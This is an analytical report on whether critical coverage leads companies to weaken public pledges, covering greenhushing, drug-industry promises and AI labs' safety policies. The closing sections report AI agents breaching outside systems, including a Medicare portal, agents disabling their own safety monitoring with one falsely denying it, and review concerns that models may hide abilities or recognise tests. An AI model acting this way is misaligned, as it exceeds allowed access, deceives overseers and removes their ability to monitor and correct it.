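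But the finding for investors may be partly an artefact. A company gets a high greenwashing score partly by disclosing an unusual amount, and companies with an unusually high score one year often have a more ordinary one the next, with or without a new law. The students also had no comparison group unaffected by the proposal, because they chose large companies likely to sell in the European Union. And since the directive was only a proposal, companies may have been reacting to something else that happened in 2023.

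### Other reasons for going quiet

Public criticism sometimes clearly causes a company to go quiet. After critics accused the online retailer Lazada of presenting "less-plastic" products as environmentally friendly, its head of sustainability left and the company stopped talking about its environmental initiatives, according to the news reports that Kondratjeva and Vītiņš cite. It is unclear from this case whether Lazada had much good work to disclose.

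In the United States, companies have also faced criticism for having environmental goals at all. MIT Sloan's *What is greenhushing?* describes companies caught between activists who accused them of greenwashing and officials in West Virginia, Louisiana, Florida and other states who condemned investing based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) principles. Research cited in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* found that firms whose investors favoured deregulation understated their environmental performance to avoid political exposure. In *The Era of Climate Hushing is Coming to an End*, Meisel (2026) blames the political backlash for much of the recent silence. Meisel, who founded the climate campaign group Clean Creatives, wrote the piece just after the midterm elections to urge companies to speak up again.

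A company that goes quiet about its environmental goals to avoid hostile politicians would not speak up just because reporters became more understanding about missed targets. Researchers therefore need to account for politics before they can use recent American data on greenhushing to estimate how much silence the press causes and what that suggests about AI companies.

Investors can also discourage companies from talking about climate. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (2024) analysed what managers at 4,921 firms said on earnings calls between 2002 and 2024. Firms whose managers talked about climate more than the firm's characteristics would predict went on to cut their emissions more, but their share prices tended to fall when the managers talked. A manager who cares mostly about the share price therefore has a reason to say nothing, even if nobody would accuse the company of hypocrisy.

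Finally, some quiet companies may have given up on their goals. ESG Today's *When Companies Go Quiet* notes that a company can call itself discreet to hide a lack of progress. But companies probably haven't abandoned their headline targets in large numbers. EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (November 2026) reported that 64 percent of the listed companies tracked had net-zero targets, about the same share as in 2025. Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026) found that leading American companies were still publishing sustainability reports. Companies could still be retreating in less visible ways, such as keeping a target for 2050 while dropping the nearer ones that require action soon, or continuing to publish a report but putting less in it.

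### When bad press leads to more disclosure

Accounting researchers have often found that companies say more about the environment when the media pay attention to it. Brown and Deegan (1998), in *The Public Disclosure of Environmental Performance Information*, compared newspaper coverage with annual reports in nine Australian industries. In most industries, environmental disclosure was higher when media attention was higher. Because they compared industries over time, they could not show that a particular story changed a particular company's report. Public concern might also have increased both coverage and disclosure. Still, if attention usually silenced companies, one would expect the opposite pattern.

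Aerts and Cormier's *Media Legitimacy and Corporate Environmental Communication* (2009), a study of North American companies, found that negative coverage led to more environmental press releases but not to more environmental disclosure in annual reports. A company can use a press release to answer its critics within days and choose the subject, while an annual report is slower and readers can compare it with the previous year's.

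Companies may also go quiet before bad news arrives, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. De Amicis and Falconieri, in *Environmental Penalties and Green Talk evidence from conference calls*, studied American-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. They found that chief executives talked less about the environment on earnings calls just before the announcement of an environmental penalty. If they then return to their usual amount of talk, a researcher who starts counting during the quiet period will record an increase.

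Much of the disclosure that follows criticism appears to be reassurance. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research that uses software to analyse company documents, describes companies whose communications became overly positive after environmental controversies. It also cites a study in which companies disclosed more, but mostly added positive information. Earlier work by Cho and Patten, summarised in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, found that companies with poor environmental records devoted more space to the environment than others did. Researchers who measure openness by counting pages or words would treat all of this as greater openness.

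Companies say less about matters that would let outsiders judge them. *Detecting Greenwashing* describes research that found that reports written under a common set of climate disclosure recommendations lacked information on strategy, metrics and targets. Another study found that banks disclosed little about the fossil-fuel industry even though they had invested heavily in it.

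## Pharmaceutical pledges on trial data, prices and patents

Drug companies have publicly promised to release trial results, limit price increases and not enforce patents. Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. List prices are public, so anyone can tell whether one has risen by more than 10 percent. A missing trial result is harder to notice, because someone first has to know that the trial took place and when it ended. Moderna promised not to enforce its patents "while the pandemic continues", and a judge eventually had to decide what that meant.

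Reporters have put pressure on the industry by naming institutions that broke the law, and researchers have done so by giving companies a month to improve their scores before publishing a ranking.

### Promises to share trial results

The American and European drug industry associations agreed on joint principles for sharing clinical trial data, which took effect in January 2014. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* searched the websites of the 50 largest companies for such promises. Of the 30 companies that belonged to at least one of the two associations, 26 had a general statement committing them to disclose trial information, while none of the 20 non-members did. The associations may have led their members to make these promises, or companies willing to make them may have been more likely to join.

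The AllTrials campaign calls for every trial to be registered and reported, according to *Getting our house in order*. *The TrialsTracker* reported that 89,000 people and 700 organisations supported the campaign. In 2015, the World Health Organization issued a statement requiring all trials to report their results. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher who co-founded AllTrials, wrote in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) that doctors, patients and campaigners could now point to an unambiguous standard whenever somebody withheld results.

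Goldacre, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods*, read 527 pages of policy from 42 companies, as the documents stood in April 2016. Among the 23 largest companies they audited, 22 promised to share summary results. But many policies gave no deadline, so a company could leave a result unpublished indefinitely without formally breaking its policy. Only six of the 23 covered unlicensed medicines and unapproved uses. Merck Serono promised that all its trials in patients would be "considered" for publication, and Purdue promised to publish the results of "many" of its trials.

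Before publishing, the researchers sent each company what they had extracted from its policy. Twenty-three companies replied. Their replies averaged 12 pages and together raised over 300 objections, which led the researchers to change seven of their 1,806 entries. Four companies said they would change their policies because of the audit. Another four had already made changes but did not make clear whether the audit was the reason.

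Eleven companies replied that they did more than their policies promised. Novo Nordisk, for instance, considered requests for data outside its stated limits, but wrote that "we do not say it anywhere" because it did not want to encourage them. Its silence resembles that of the companies that went quiet about environmental goals, but it did not mention criticism, so counting its understated promise as evidence of fear of criticism would be a mistake.

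### Naming the institutions that broke the law

American law was clearer than the policies. Since 2007 it has required the sponsors of many trials to post results on a federal website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial's end. The government can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for each trial whose results are late.

In December 2015 Charles Piller and Natalia Bronshtein of the health news site STAT published the first detailed review of how well institutions complied with trial reporting requirements. Khamsi, in *Storygram*, reprints their investigation with annotations. They identified about 9,000 trials that had to report and focused on 98 universities, nonprofits and companies that had each been involved in at least 20 of them. Academic institutions had reported late or not at all 90 percent of the time, and companies 74 percent of the time. Only the drug companies Eli Lilly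 and AbbVie had met their deadlines more than half the time, and the government had not fined anyone.

Staffing probably explains part of the gap between companies and universities. Eli Lilly employed seven people full-time to post results, while Stanford said that many of its professors could not manage the work. AbbVie's record, one of the better ones, was less impressive than it looked. The company achieved it mainly by diligently applying for extensions, and the law required results for only 25 of the 459 registered trials it was involved in.

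STAT's questions had some effect before the article appeared. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had failed to report the results of two trials of an experimental drug in which 13 of 37 volunteers suffered serious harm. After STAT contacted the hospital, it rushed to submit both sets of results, one of which was more than two years late.

STAT repeated its analysis two years later on about 18,700 trials. Becker's Hospital Review reported that major research universities had posted 58 percent of required results as of September 2015 and 77 percent as of September 2017. These percentages include results posted late, so they can't be compared directly with the 90 percent in the first article. Sponsors still reported results late for four in ten trials.

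### How much was the press and how much the law

The article and the new rules came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, had proposed a stricter reporting policy in November 2014, about a year before STAT's article, according to CenterWatch's *HHS/NIH finalize requirements for clinical trial reporting*. According to Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency*, the government released its final rules on 16 September 2016. They took effect the following January. Universities therefore improved their reporting while officials were publicly threatening to fine them and cut off their grants.

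However, the first deadlines for results under the new rule fell in January 2018, after STAT's second measurement. The older legal duty had also achieved little by itself. In March 2015 Mad in America quoted a Duke University study in which only 41.5 percent of industry-funded trials and 27.7 percent of academic trials without NIH funding had reported results after five years.

Many of the institutions that improved the most were ones STAT had named as poor performers, including Memorial Sloan Kettering, Stanford and the University of Pittsburgh. On average, they went from reporting 35 percent of their studies to 76 percent. This increase exaggerates the effect of being named, because the average covers institutions picked out for having improved, and they had more room to improve than others. Valeant Pharmaceuticals, the University of Nebraska and two other institutions still reported fewer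 than a fifth of their trials on time.

In *Transparency on trial*, a follow-up for Science, Piller (2020) reported that the NIH said the STAT article had led to immediate improvement. The agency had some reason to prefer that explanation, since the alternative was that institutions had acted only once the NIH threatened them. But it also had the data, and its account fits the timing.

The government mostly did not carry out its threats. In 2016 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, had promised to flag violators on the website, remarking that nobody wanted to be on "the wall of shame". By January 2020 the NIH had posted no notices and withheld no grants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had collected no fines. Sponsors had broken the reporting rule in more than 55 percent of the 4,768 trials that Piller checked, and 30 of the 184 sponsors with at least five trials due had never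 met a deadline. But 20 large drug companies had met every requirement, and Memorial Sloan Kettering, Duke and Johns Hopkins, all poor performers in 2017, had complied in nearly all their trials.

Publicity and the law probably worked together. Reporters could name offenders because the law had set a deadline and the website recorded who had missed it. The companies may also have feared fines, even though nobody had yet imposed any, so their good record doesn't prove that embarrassment alone was enough to make them comply.

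### Keeping count after the reporters leave

Trial results keep falling due after a newspaper investigation is published. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker connected with AllTrials and from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and how many days late it is, and ranks the sponsors. The institute says it does this because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Piller used the tracker's data for his investigation in Science.

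Patrick McNeilly of the FDA told a conference that the agency would not "blanketly accept" a list of trials that outsiders called non-compliant, because only the FDA had some of the relevant information. Piller replied that few registered trials qualified for the exemptions that depended on such information, and that his analysis and the tracker both excluded those that did.

The FDA has since become somewhat more active. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA (2026) said it had sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March, and estimated that 29.6 percent of trials very likely to be covered by the law still had no results on the website. It sent noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026,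 *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Companies have also reported trial results more often than public institutions in France. Private sponsors had posted results in registries within three years for 69 percent of their trials completed there in 2021, compared with 21 percent for public sponsors, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). European law allows fines for failing to report, but regulators have rarely imposed them.

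### Thirty days to improve a score

The Good Pharma Scorecard offers a rare test of how companies react to criticism when they have time to respond. In *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019) scored 12 large drug companies on whether they shared data about individual trial participants with outside researchers. They chose companies that were among the 20 largest and had won American approval for a new kind of drug in 2015.

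A company could earn 20 percentage points for each of five things:

- registering the relevant trials, so that other researchers knew they existed;
- giving access to usable data and to full reports or equivalent documents;
- explaining how to request data;
- publishing the number of requests each year and what became of them;
- committing to share data by a deadline, usually six months after a drug's approval or 18 months after the trial ended, whichever was later.

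The researchers had drawn these standards from ten existing guidelines and asked outside experts, patients and 11 drug companies to comment on them. Companies could therefore object to a standard before anyone applied it to them.

The researchers assessed the policies between June 2017 and January 2018. In February 2018 they sent each company the data behind its score, but not the ranking. The companies then had 30 days to correct errors and change their policies. The researchers checked again in April and May and published both sets of scores in July 2019.

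Three companies changed their policies. AstraZeneca promised to report each year on the requests it received. Novartis added deadlines where it had given none. Gilead greatly expanded its policy, though the researchers couldn't confirm that it did so because of the Scorecard. The number of companies with full marks rose from three to four, and the median score from 63 to 80 percent.

Three companies already had full marks, and three of the other nine improved within a few months. That is a reasonable result for a letter, but a modest one, because the other six did not improve, including the two that had no data-sharing policy.

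The study has no comparison group, and many drug companies were expanding their data sharing in those years, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The researchers could not test how easy it was to obtain the data, so a company could raise its score by adding a sentence to its policy. Ross received research support through Yale from Johnson & Johnson, one of the companies that scored full marks, but the researchers published their criteria, so anyone can check the scoring.

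Novartis made its pledge more explicit under scrutiny, which matters for AI companies because it shows that criticism does not always lead companies to promise less. A policy without a deadline lost 20 points on the Scorecard, so Novartis had a reason to be specific. Researchers who rank every company can mark one down for never setting a deadline, even though a reporter looking for broken promises would have no story about it.

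The private warning may have helped as well. It let each company fix its policy before publication and be ranked on its improved score, although readers could still see the earlier one. But the Scorecard combined the warning with a public ranking, and nobody tested either one alone. Fixing the policy also cost companies little. A month's notice would have less effect on an AI company that could improve its score only by delaying a valuable model.

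### Allergan's single-digit promise

In the summer of 2016 Americans were angry about drug prices, especially the price of Mylan's EpiPen. This emergency treatment for severe allergic reactions had risen in price by 400 percent since 2009. On 6 September Brent Saunders, chief executive of Botox maker Allergan, published what he called a "social contract" with patients. Bloomberg's *Allergan CEO lays out plan to buck trend of rising drug prices* (2016) described it as a response to the public outcry. Saunders was the first chief executive of a major drugmaker to promise to limit price increases, according to Fierce Pharma's *Allergan CEO swears off big price hikes in manifesto*.

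Allergan CEO Saunders pledged that the company would raise the price of a branded drug at most once a year, by a single-digit percentage. Becker's Hospital Review's *Allergan CEO pledges ‘social contract’ on drug prices* reported that he also expected the overall cost of its drugs, after rebates and discounts to insurers and others, to rise by no more than low-to-mid single digits. Healio (2016) quoted a further promise not to make major price increases on drugs close to losing their patents unless costs had risen correspondingly.

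Outsiders could check the first promise against published list prices, but they had to rely on Allergan for the second because drug companies negotiate rebates privately. Saunders partly addressed this by promising to publish the overall net effect of Allergan's pricing. BioPharma Dive thought this disclosure was perhaps as important as the limit. The promise about patents would be the hardest to check, because it depends on what counts as a major increase and on the company's costs.

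Allergan kept its first round of price increases, announced around the start of 2017, under its 10 percent limit. It raised the prices of Carafate, Fetzima and Liletta by 9.5 percent each, Minastrin by 9 percent and Teflaro by 5 percent, according to BioSpace's *As Promised, Allergan Unveils Single-Digit Price Hikes for 9 Brand Name Drugs*. Xconomy's *At Allergan And Other Pharmas, Price Transparency Has Limits* observed that the increases had stayed under 10 percent "sometimes barely". A price that rises 9.5 percent a year doubles in less than eight years.

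Several increases clearly clustered just under the limit. One would need to compare them with the increases for the same drugs in earlier years to tell whether the limit held prices down or gave Allergan a respectable number to aim for. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reported that the average list price increase across the company's products was 6.7 percent for 2017, and that Allergan expected 2 to 3 percent after rebates. On those figures, Allergan was also keeping its second promise, though only the company could know the rebates.

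A few other drugmakers followed. Later in 2016, Novo Nordisk promised to keep its price increases in single digits, and in 2017 Sanofi promised to keep its US price increases within the forecast growth of national health spending. Sanofi's limit was stricter than Allergan's, and because it was tied to an outside forecast, the company couldn't choose the number.

Public criticism from President Trump led Pfizer to postpone price increases in 2018, but there is little sign that it changed the company's pricing policy. Pfizer raised the prices of dozens of drugs on 1 July. On 9 July Trump said that Pfizer and others should be ashamed. The next day the company agreed to reverse the increases until the end of the year, or until the president's plan on drug prices took effect if that came sooner. Pfizer kept its promise, and patients got about six months of lower list prices. In November it announced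 new increases for January. Trump could push for new laws, so a newspaper making the same complaint might have achieved less.

### What Moderna promised about its patents

On 8 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had been authorised in Europe or the United States, Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to combat it. It also offered to license its patents for the post-pandemic period. It did not say what would count as the end of the pandemic.

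On 7 March 2022 Moderna published what it called an update to its patent pledge, promising never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said vaccine supply was no longer a barrier in other countries, and that it expected companies using its technology there to respect its intellectual property. Beginning that August, it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States, Britain and four other European countries over their vaccine, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024).

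In London, separate judges heard the disputes over the patents and the pledge. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge protected them until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised that the international emergency was over. Moderna argued that the pandemic period had ended in Britain by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it needed, and that the 2022 update had in any case ended the pledge.

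In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court held that Moderna's pledge gave Pfizer and BioNTech permission to use its patents, even though there was no contract and they had not relied on the pledge. A patent is only a right to stop others from using an invention, so a company that says it will not enforce one is in effect allowing them to use it. But Moderna could withdraw its permission and had done so on 7 March 2022, so Pfizer and BioNTech were protected for 17 months.

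The pledge ended with a long paragraph of standard wording for investors. American securities law partly protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and warn that things may turn out differently. In this paragraph, Moderna labelled its statements about enforcing patents as forecasts and described them as "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge accepted that this was largely boilerplate, but held that a reasonable reader would have considered it and understood that Moderna could change its mind, even during the pandemic. Like the footnote in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the paragraph left the company a way out that few readers of the main promise would have noticed.

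### What the dated revision did for Moderna

The 2022 update gave Moderna a definite date from which it could claim damages. The law firm Pinsent Masons explained that if Moderna's win survived on appeal, Pfizer and BioNTech would owe damages on British sales after 7 March 2022. According to the High Court's *Judgment Summary Mr Justice Meade Moderna v Pfizer* (2024), the two companies could keep selling the vaccine because Moderna had asked only for money.

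Without the update, Moderna would have had to argue about when the pandemic ended. The judge found that the pledge did not make the date clear, but said he would choose Pfizer and BioNTech's date of May 2023 over Moderna's if he had to. Moderna might also have argued that it withdrew its permission when it sued in September 2022. Either way, Moderna would probably have lost at least six months of damages. The judge also held that Moderna did not have to give its rivals notice, so the update took effect the day Moderna published it.

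In the update, Moderna led with its new commitment to poorer countries and did not say that the pandemic was over or that it was withdrawing anything. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the update was too unclear to end the pledge. The judge disagreed, and supported his reading with a Wall Street Journal report published the same day as the update. In it, Peter Loftus wrote that Moderna "signaled it was prepared to begin enforcing patents in wealthier countries", and quoted its chief executive asking why the company should not be rewarded for its inventions.

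Press coverage thus helped the company in court because it showed that people had understood the change at the time. A company that uses soft language to hide a revision may avoid criticism for a while, but a judge could later find that it never made the revision. AI companies could face a similar risk if somebody with a legal claim had relied on a safety commitment, though a promise to other patent users is very different from a promise about testing models.

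Ian Turner of Pinsent Masons warned patent holders to "take heed of the potential ramifications of statements seeking good PR". A cautious company might word its next pledge more precisely, or not make one. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech all said they would appeal, according to The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*. The Court of Appeal's *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025) dealt with the patent ruling, not the pledge ruling.

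### Which promises lasted

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies on sharing trial data | The wording, but rarely how easy it was to get the data | Some companies added deadlines or annual reports, and others stayed vague |
| The NIH's 2016 threat to flag violators and cut grants | Whether notices appeared and grants stopped | Not carried out by January 2020 |
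| Allergan's limit on price increases | List prices, but not rebates | Kept in the first round, with several increases just under the limit |
| Pfizer's postponement of price increases | List prices | Kept until it expired, after which prices rose |
| Moderna's patent pledge | The text of both statements, and any lawsuits | Narrowed openly to 92 countries after 17 months |

The easiest promises to check were also fairly easy to keep. Allergan gave up little by promising single-digit price increases, because it could still raise a price by 9.5 percent, and Pfizer gave up only half a year of higher prices. Moderna's promise could have cost it far more, and the company narrowed it once vaccines were plentiful and its patents were worth enforcing. None of these companies seems to have weakened a pledge because of harsh coverage, but these are well-known cases, and they leave out any company that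 decided against making a pledge.

Trial reporting improved most where outsiders could compare every institution against the same deadline. The law set that deadline, so reporters and researchers could hold an institution to it even if the institution had never promised anything. Reporters could also hold Allergan to its own 10 percent limit on price increases, but a rival that had made no such promise could raise a price by 15 percent without breaking its word.

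## What AI companies did after critical coverage

None of the drug companies in the well-known cases seems to have weakened a pledge because of harsh coverage. But in AI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has said that critics' attitude to revisions would have been a reason to promise less. He explained his thinking in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, on the day the company released the policy in February 2026.

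### Karnofsky's reasons for promising less

Karnofsky had always expected Anthropic to rewrite its first RSP. He was frustrated that people treated the document as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. If he had thought about revisions that way in 2023, he wrote, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version. Because the old policy had proved rigid, he also came to favour "fewer commitments" when a company can't tell what a promise will require, though he didn't rule out tightening the policy again later. He would rather see companies compete on the content of their Risk Reports than on the wording of their policies.

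This somewhat supports the prediction that harsh criticism leads companies to promise less. But Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before the headlines about it, and his main reasons concerned how the old one worked inside the company.

One reason was that some of the old RSP's goals were out of reach. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once Anthropic's models reached certain capabilities, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either bet on measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

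Another reason was the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities so that Anthropic would not have to pause. He expected a pause to bring little public benefit, because Anthropic might lose the ability to show that its models were safe long before it could persuade others that they were dangerous. It had been in that position since it switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

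Most of the critics who frustrated Karnofsky were not journalists. He was writing for people who follow safety frameworks closely, some of whom had argued about the RSP with Anthropic employees for years. Newspapers made the same accusation to a far larger audience, but his post can't show how much difference that made.

His remark about 2023 is also a guess about what he would have done, and he made it while defending a decision he had led. Even if he is right, the public might have lost little from a less ambitious first policy, since he thinks Anthropic could not have met the most ambitious parts of the one it adopted in time.

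The same post also contains evidence for the opposite prediction. In 2023 Karnofsky expected these policies to work because companies would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had publicly linked to safety. He believes this happened with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Making a model resist them takes work from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks Anthropic would not have done it as well without a public goal.

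After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change to those safeguards often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk but did not rule them out. If he was right, having to explain changes publicly made Anthropic more cautious before any outsider had criticised it.

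### What the critics replied

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled in a comment that Anthropic employees had described the RSP as an explicit commitment. He had warned them that nobody could achieve the promised security against state-backed hackers, and by his account many dismissed him as ignorant. He therefore agreed with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thought people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

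In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that a good reason for breaking a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences. He also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than breaking the policy silently later or rewriting it just before a release. He would penalise a company for openly revising a commitment, but less than for quietly dropping it.

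Mowshowitz objected strongly to Karnofsky's complaint that people had treated the RSP as binding. He thought the anger that follows a broken promise had enforced the policy. If Anthropic responds by making no more firm promises, critics lose that means of enforcement. He wanted the company to stop using the word "commitment" and describe its plans as intentions.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, conceded part of this. He thought the new policy was better, but said the company's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the promises sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism.

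Thomas also said that staff had been discussing a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025, and that many had been able to see similar drafts for at least three months. Outsiders kept relying on the promise while Anthropic was preparing to drop it, and the open announcement did not help those who needed to know earlier.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post worried that safety advocates were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". That description is unfair to OpenAI, which has its own safety framework. But climate activists treated BP and Exxon in a similarly uneven way, and if the commenter is right, a company can attract more criticism by promising more.

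### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the RSP four times between April and July 2026. It recorded every revision in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and published marked-up comparisons for the first three.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research, and added that Anthropic might pause even where the policy does not require it | Mostly clarification |
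| 3.2 (29 April) | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, limited which staff must see fully unredacted Risk Reports, and required Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed, mostly looser |

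Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared five weeks after the headlines about the dropped promise to pause. It added a statement that Anthropic might pause anyway, which looks like a response to the coverage, although the company called it a clarification. The pledge is vague, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has considered pausing.

The most important change was to the threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross the threshold if AI progress reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, as long as automation plausibly explained much of the increase and the trend could lead to further acceleration.

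In version 3.4, Anthropic made the test based on the rate of progress harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it. The threshold also determines when the company's conditional promises to delay apply. A narrower threshold makes these commitments less likely to take effect.

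Anthropic explained the change. Suppose AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would be without them, but other factors slow research down, so the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might just continue. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. A critic could answer that a company in this position already relies heavily on AI for its research, which is when outside review would be most useful.

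The distinction soon mattered. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If METR measured progress the same way as Anthropic, that rate is just short of the doubling in the April wording. Under the July wording, Anthropic must also compare the current pace with its fastest earlier progress.

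Anthropic explained version 3.3 in much less detail. It made the biological threshold easier to reach by lowering the scale of harm covered, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. But it also made the threshold harder to reach by asking whether a model could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, rather than whether it would significantly help a team with expert support. In the change log, Anthropic wrote only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", so readers have to compare the two versions to see both effects.

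Version 3.4 also changed Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports inside the company, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. This is plausible, but the employees who can see the full text are the people best placed to object to a misleading public version.

### What METR found in the Risk Report

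Risk Reports were the main thing Anthropic offered when it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the RSP since the previous report. It also argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own, and names several ways this argument could fail. For instance, the models might hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

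METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

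An outside group saw redacted material and told the public that the material made the company look worse, which is good evidence that the new policy led to more openness about actual risk. Karnofsky had written in February that Anthropic wanted regular outside reviews well before the policy required them, because both reviewers and the company needed practice. He also acknowledged that Anthropic would have little recourse if a reviewer it had chosen criticised it unfairly over private details.

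METR's criticism had no automatic consequence, however. A finding of inadequate safeguards could have required Anthropic to pause under the old RSP, but the new one lets Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to respond to an unfavourable review.

### OpenAI's rewrite and its incident reports

OpenAI's largest changes in 2026 followed incidents with its own models. When it announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, it stressed, according to Axios, that the Hugging Face breach was not the only reason for the new measures and that it was becoming stricter in general because its models could do more. The claim is credible, because a model that might cross the framework's critical threshold would have forced OpenAI to work out its rules anyway. The company also paused some training, and it stopped many research projects involving its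 Astra model and cyberattacks until they could meet a tougher security standard.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. A company may expect milder coverage when it admits to a problem that another company has already admitted to, but OpenAI's disclosure may also have shown Anthropic where to look.

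OpenAI went on to disclose many more incidents, and by 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, months before the public learned of them. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government Medicare portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

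OpenAI continued its disclosures after the bad press. On 20 October it described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. A company that wanted only to protect its image would probably have omitted that admission.

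In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also requires a written argument that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

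These rules are more specific than the "sufficiently minimized" standard in the 2025 framework. But a description of current practice is weaker than a promise to continue it, and outsiders can't time the 35 seconds themselves.

### A ranking that faulted its own winner

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their pause pledges, and said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios.

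Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information, plus a survey of the companies. This method gives a company credit for disclosure even when it has weakened a promise, so a company can't easily raise its grade by disclosing less. But a company that publishes a lot might score well without being much safer.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the Index was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He had an incentive to say so, but more companies were taking part. Five of the nine completed the survey, which had drawn little or no interest at first.

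Meta was one of the five, and it rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers faulted it for weakening its pause pledge. xAI did not respond to the survey, fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The risk of a bad grade apparently did not persuade xAI to answer, which suggests that rankings most influence companies that want a reputation for safety.

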